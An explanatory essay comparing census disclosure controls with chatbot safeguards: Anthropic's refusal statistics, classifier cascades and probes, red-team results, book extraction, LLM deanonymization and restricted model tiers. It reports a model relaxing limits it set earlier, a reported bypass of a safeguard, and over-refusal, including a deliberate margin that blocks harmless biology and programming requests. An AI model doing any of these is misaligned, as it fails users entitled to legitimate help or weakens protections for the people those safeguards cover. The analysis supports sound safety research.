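Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released to the public in September, measures two kinds of error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Anthropic turned the classifiers off and tested several models in seven languages, each with and without the standing instructions it uses on its own website.

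| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: no instructions | With instructions | Harmless requests refused: no instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.9% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

With the instructions, every model handled more of the harmful requests safely but also refused more of the harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, unsafe answers fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, and it refused about one harmless request in 300.

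These rates depend on what the graders count as harm. In one case, the model declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and marks down many answers of this kind, though some public health workers would probably approve of them. Output checkers can also disagree about whether a table with a count of eight is safe, but they agree on the count itself.

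Longer conversations were harder for Fable 5.1. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, it behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without the instructions (plus or minus 14 percentage points) and 94% with them (plus or minus 7). Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation, and they saw this across several subjects.

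Wrongful refusals can be far more common in a specialist field. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen both toxic and harmless biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 distinguished the two much better, refusing 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 engaged with almost everything.

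Sonnet 5's rate of 37.6% is more than 60 times its rate on harmless requests in Anthropic's test without instructions. Part of the gap may come from classifiers, which Anthropic had turned off. The rest presumably comes from the subject matter, and a biologist would learn little from the average across all subjects.

A refusal also doesn't prove that the model recognised a danger. In *BioFirewall*, the share of toxins caught is about ten times higher when refusals are counted as detections than when they are left out. Similarly, an output checker who rejected every table that mentioned diabetes would stop some unsafe tables without reviewing any of them.

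### Filters for copied text

A *verbatim filter* compares an answer with a store of protected text and blocks the answer if a long enough run of words matches. Like a minimum count, the rule is easy to state and a program can apply it instantly. But choosing the length takes judgement, because a limit of five words would block ordinary phrases and a limit of 100 would let through a short medical note in full.

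The filter also needs a copy of whatever it protects. A publisher can supply a novel, but nobody could compile a list of everyone's secrets, and holding one would be dangerous. Even with such a list, the filter would catch only the listed wording, so a model that has learned someone's diagnosis from its training data could still state it in a new sentence.

Models store long passages from their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long parts of copyrighted books from four models that companies offer to the public. Earlier work had found the same in models with downloadable weights, and described extraction from one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, as straightforward for some books. Companies facing copyright claims argue that training on books is fair use because it transforms them, but the passages remain in the models however the courts rule on that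 argument.

This is good evidence that the safeguards on those four models could fail, but weaker evidence about personal information. A famous book probably appears many times in the training data, in whole or in quotations, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Someone's home address may appear only once, so the experiment with books can't show how often a model would repeat it.

### Classifiers that score each answer

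A classifier is a separate AI system that reads a conversation and scores how likely it is to contain forbidden content. If the score passes a cutoff, the system blocks the answer. Anthropic calls its versions *constitutional classifiers* because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules called a constitution.

Running a second system takes computing time, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates from the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the classifier reads and writes. Anthropic's classifiers read the whole question and answer but write at most one token, so they need less computing than a classifier that reasons in writing before it decides. Even so, the 2025 system increased computing use by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes its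 successor.

The 2025 system used one classifier for questions and another for answers alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced these with a single classifier that evaluates each answer together with its question. Hired testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is less than half the old one, but the difference could be luck, because at the old rate testers would find two or fewer failures in 226,000 attempts about one time in five.

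The new classifier also used about 50% more compute, so the team put a lighter one in front of it. The light classifier reads every exchange and passes on about 10% to an updated full classifier, which uses three times as much compute per exchange. If the light check uses 1 unit, 100 exchanges take 100 + (10 × 3) = 130 units, instead of the 300 needed to run the full classifier on all of them. The light classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anyone itself. Alves and Ritchie recommend a similar approach for research outputs, with junior staff or software clearing the routine ones.

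In the final version, a *probe* does the initial screening. It is a small calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds very little computation. The whole system uses one-fortieth as much computation as the single classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system scored conversations without blocking them and flagged 0.05% of them.

Most flags can be wrong even when the system flags few exchanges. Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are dangerous, and the system flags 5,000, including 99 of the dangerous ones. Then 98% of the flags are mistakes, although only about one harmless exchange in 2,000 is flagged.

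The flag rate doesn't measure misses either. The evidence on misses is that, in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. The secure research facilities have not reported as strong a test of their output checkers. But the questions all concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the result doesn't carry over to private information.

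### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, cover a much wider range of topics: hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of them flags a request, a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many exchanges, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of traffic.

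Anthropic knew that many of these requests were harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Facilities that set a minimum count of 10, when three would prevent exact subtraction, have a margin for the same reason.

The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 at first handed over almost every question. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related handovers by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday questions, such as those about symptoms and lab results. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests. If so, most of the biology questions that Fable 5 handed over in June and July did not need to be. Anthropic's defence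 is that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months.

Outside pressure can also lead a developer to widen its safety margin. Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 because Amazon researchers had found a way around one of its safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do everything in the researchers' report, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

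### What people read afterwards

People mostly review a chatbot's answers after they have been sent, or when a program's result is uncertain. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier that identifies the rule a request seems to break and gives a confidence score. An operator can block the clear cases automatically and send uncertain ones to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. Staff can also count the mistakes under each rule, which they couldn't do if the classifier only labeled requests "unsafe".

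Anthropic keeps all traffic from Fable 5 and its other most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to find wrongful blocks. It logs every time a person looks at the data.

Reading a random sample would rarely turn up a leak. If one answer in a million exposes somebody, staff who read 10,000 answers have about a 1% chance of seeing such an answer. They would do better to read what the classifiers flag, but then they won't see the kinds of leak the classifiers miss.

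### Working out who somebody is

A chatbot can expose someone without having memorised anything about them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that language models can link large numbers of accounts under made-up names to real people or to each other. They did better than older methods, and worked where those methods had no organised data to use. The experiments used only publicly available models and services. The paper advises people who keep one username to assume that others can identify them, and warns that each small detail they post makes identification more likely.

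The Census Bureau's simulated attacker needed a file of people's addresses, sexes and ages in the same form as the census. If ordinary posts can serve instead, an attacker can try to match far more people. Under the EDPB's test, an inference from those posts is also a real inference about an individual, because it depends on that person's own writing.

None of the layers is well suited to stopping deanonymization. The user may supply the posts, in which case the company has no confidential record to protect. The answer may be a name that appears on hundreds of public web pages, and a verbatim filter has nothing to compare it with. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* gives a pessimistic assessment of the companies' ability to detect this use, because answers that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together.

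### Secrets without borders

All of this makes it hard to say what counts as a private fact in ordinary language. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that the usual methods of protecting data rely on too narrow a definition. They discuss differential privacy and deleting sensitive details from the text before training.

Deletion works if the sensitive part has a recognisable form, such as a phone number. But the sentence "our village vet has started chemotherapy" contains no name or number, and everyone in the village knows who it means. It is appropriate for the vet's sister to say this to a friend while arranging lifts to the hospital, but not for a stranger to repeat it to the vet's clients. On a census form, by contrast, one promise of confidentiality covers every answer.

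Differential privacy works without anyone identifying the secret, but somebody has to decide what counts as one record. Suppose each message is a record, with an ε of 0.69, so that one message can at most double an attacker's odds. If ten villagers each write one message about the vet's illness, the odds can double ten times, to 1,024 times their original value. Treating everything one villager wrote as a single record gives the same result, because the messages came from ten different people. The vet may not have written any of them. A developer could treat the whole village as one record, but the noise needed to hide whole communities would leave the model much less to learn from.

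Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people wrote explicitly for public use. The big developers have not done this. Anthropic says it trained Fable 5.1 on publicly available material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Its crawler does not access pages that need a password. But a village forum can be open to anyone online even though its members are writing for their neighbours.

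Later systems address parts of the problem. Google's Urania gives a mathematical guarantee for summaries of text, but only for one conversation at a time. Classifiers that read an answer together with the question use some context, but they can't tell whether the person asking about the vet is the sister or a client.

Record-based guarantees are still useful despite this argument. With a small ε, a detail that appears in only one message has little effect on the model, so an attacker can't learn much about it. That would help protect an address that appears once in the training data, but it is a much narrower guarantee than saying that a model "preserves privacy".

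### Public and restricted versions of a model

Companies can also control who can use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. It gave access to the members of a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*). In early June, it set out to add about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

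A week later, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 was for everyone and passed riskier questions to weaker models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and was for approved users. The current versions keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes.

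| | Who has access | What they get | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public table | Anyone | Figures with less detail, or with some withheld | Once, before publication |
| Secure research facility | Approved researchers | Records close to the originals | Staff check each result before it leaves |
| Fable | Any user | The full model, except on flagged subjects | Automatic, during every answer |
| Mythos | Approved users | The same model with fewer restrictions | Some automatic blocks lifted |

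Like a public table, Fable needs to have its protection built into the product. Handing a question to a less capable model is rather like coarsening data, since the user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

A secure facility gives approved researchers more detailed data and checks their results more strictly, because the results will become public. With Mythos, Anthropic similarly gives approved users more capable answers, but it checks those answers less. Checking less is reasonable if the danger is what a malicious person would do with an answer. It would be the wrong design for protecting confidential records, because a trustworthy researcher can still publish an unsafe table by mistake.

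Anthropic at first planned for Fable 5 to give less help with advanced AI development without telling users, according to the model's 319-page safety document (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers protested, and the day after the launch Anthropic promised to tell users when it happened. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told Fortune (2026), warning that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

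As with the Census Bureau's altered ages, users would have had trouble noticing, because someone who gets one poor answer from a chatbot can't easily tell whether the company weakened it or the model did badly.

### Thresholds, appeals and logs

A minimum count has no obvious equivalent for a sentence about one person. An operator could count sources instead, and let a model repeat a personal fact only if at least ten independent public documents contain it. This rule would block a fact published only in one official notice. It would also allow a rumour that ten websites had copied from each other, unless someone checked that the sources were independent.

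Chatbot operators can set a cutoff on a classifier's score. In one test, Cunningham and colleagues chose the cutoff so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in the public WildChat collection. As with the 2020 Census's privacy-loss budget, they first decided how much usefulness to give up, and then measured the remaining risk. A researcher in a secure facility can check that a table meets the minimum count of ten before submitting it, but a chatbot's user can't calculate a classifier's score in advance.

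An appeal would let somebody re-examine a blocked answer and release it. At the Census Bureau, a division can appeal a refusal to a committee of executives. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users get a notice, an answer from another model and a button for reporting mistakes. The company uses the reports to improve its classifiers but doesn't promise a decision on the request itself. The verification programmes are for deciding whether to trust a person, which helps a professional who keeps getting blocked but not someone with one urgent question.

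Users may also not know what to appeal against. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. To discourage organised attacks, Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those flagged as biology, so some users also pay for requests that were blocked by mistake.

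An agency can easily keep a log of its past releases because its tables are public anyway, but a log of a chatbot's answers contains private conversations. The longer a company keeps them, the more there is to steal or misuse. Anthropic's 30-day retention period is a compromise between that danger and the need to notice patterns. An output checker may have to compare a new table with one from several years ago, but nearly all of a chatbot's answers from that long ago would be gone.

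The company could store less about each user but keep it for longer, for example by keeping a running count of requests that came close to the cutoff and deleting their text. The Census Bureau's limit on the number of estimates from one sample works in a similar way. But the Bureau applies that limit to a project whose members it knows by name, while a chatbot's user can avoid the count by opening a second account or asking another company's model the next question.
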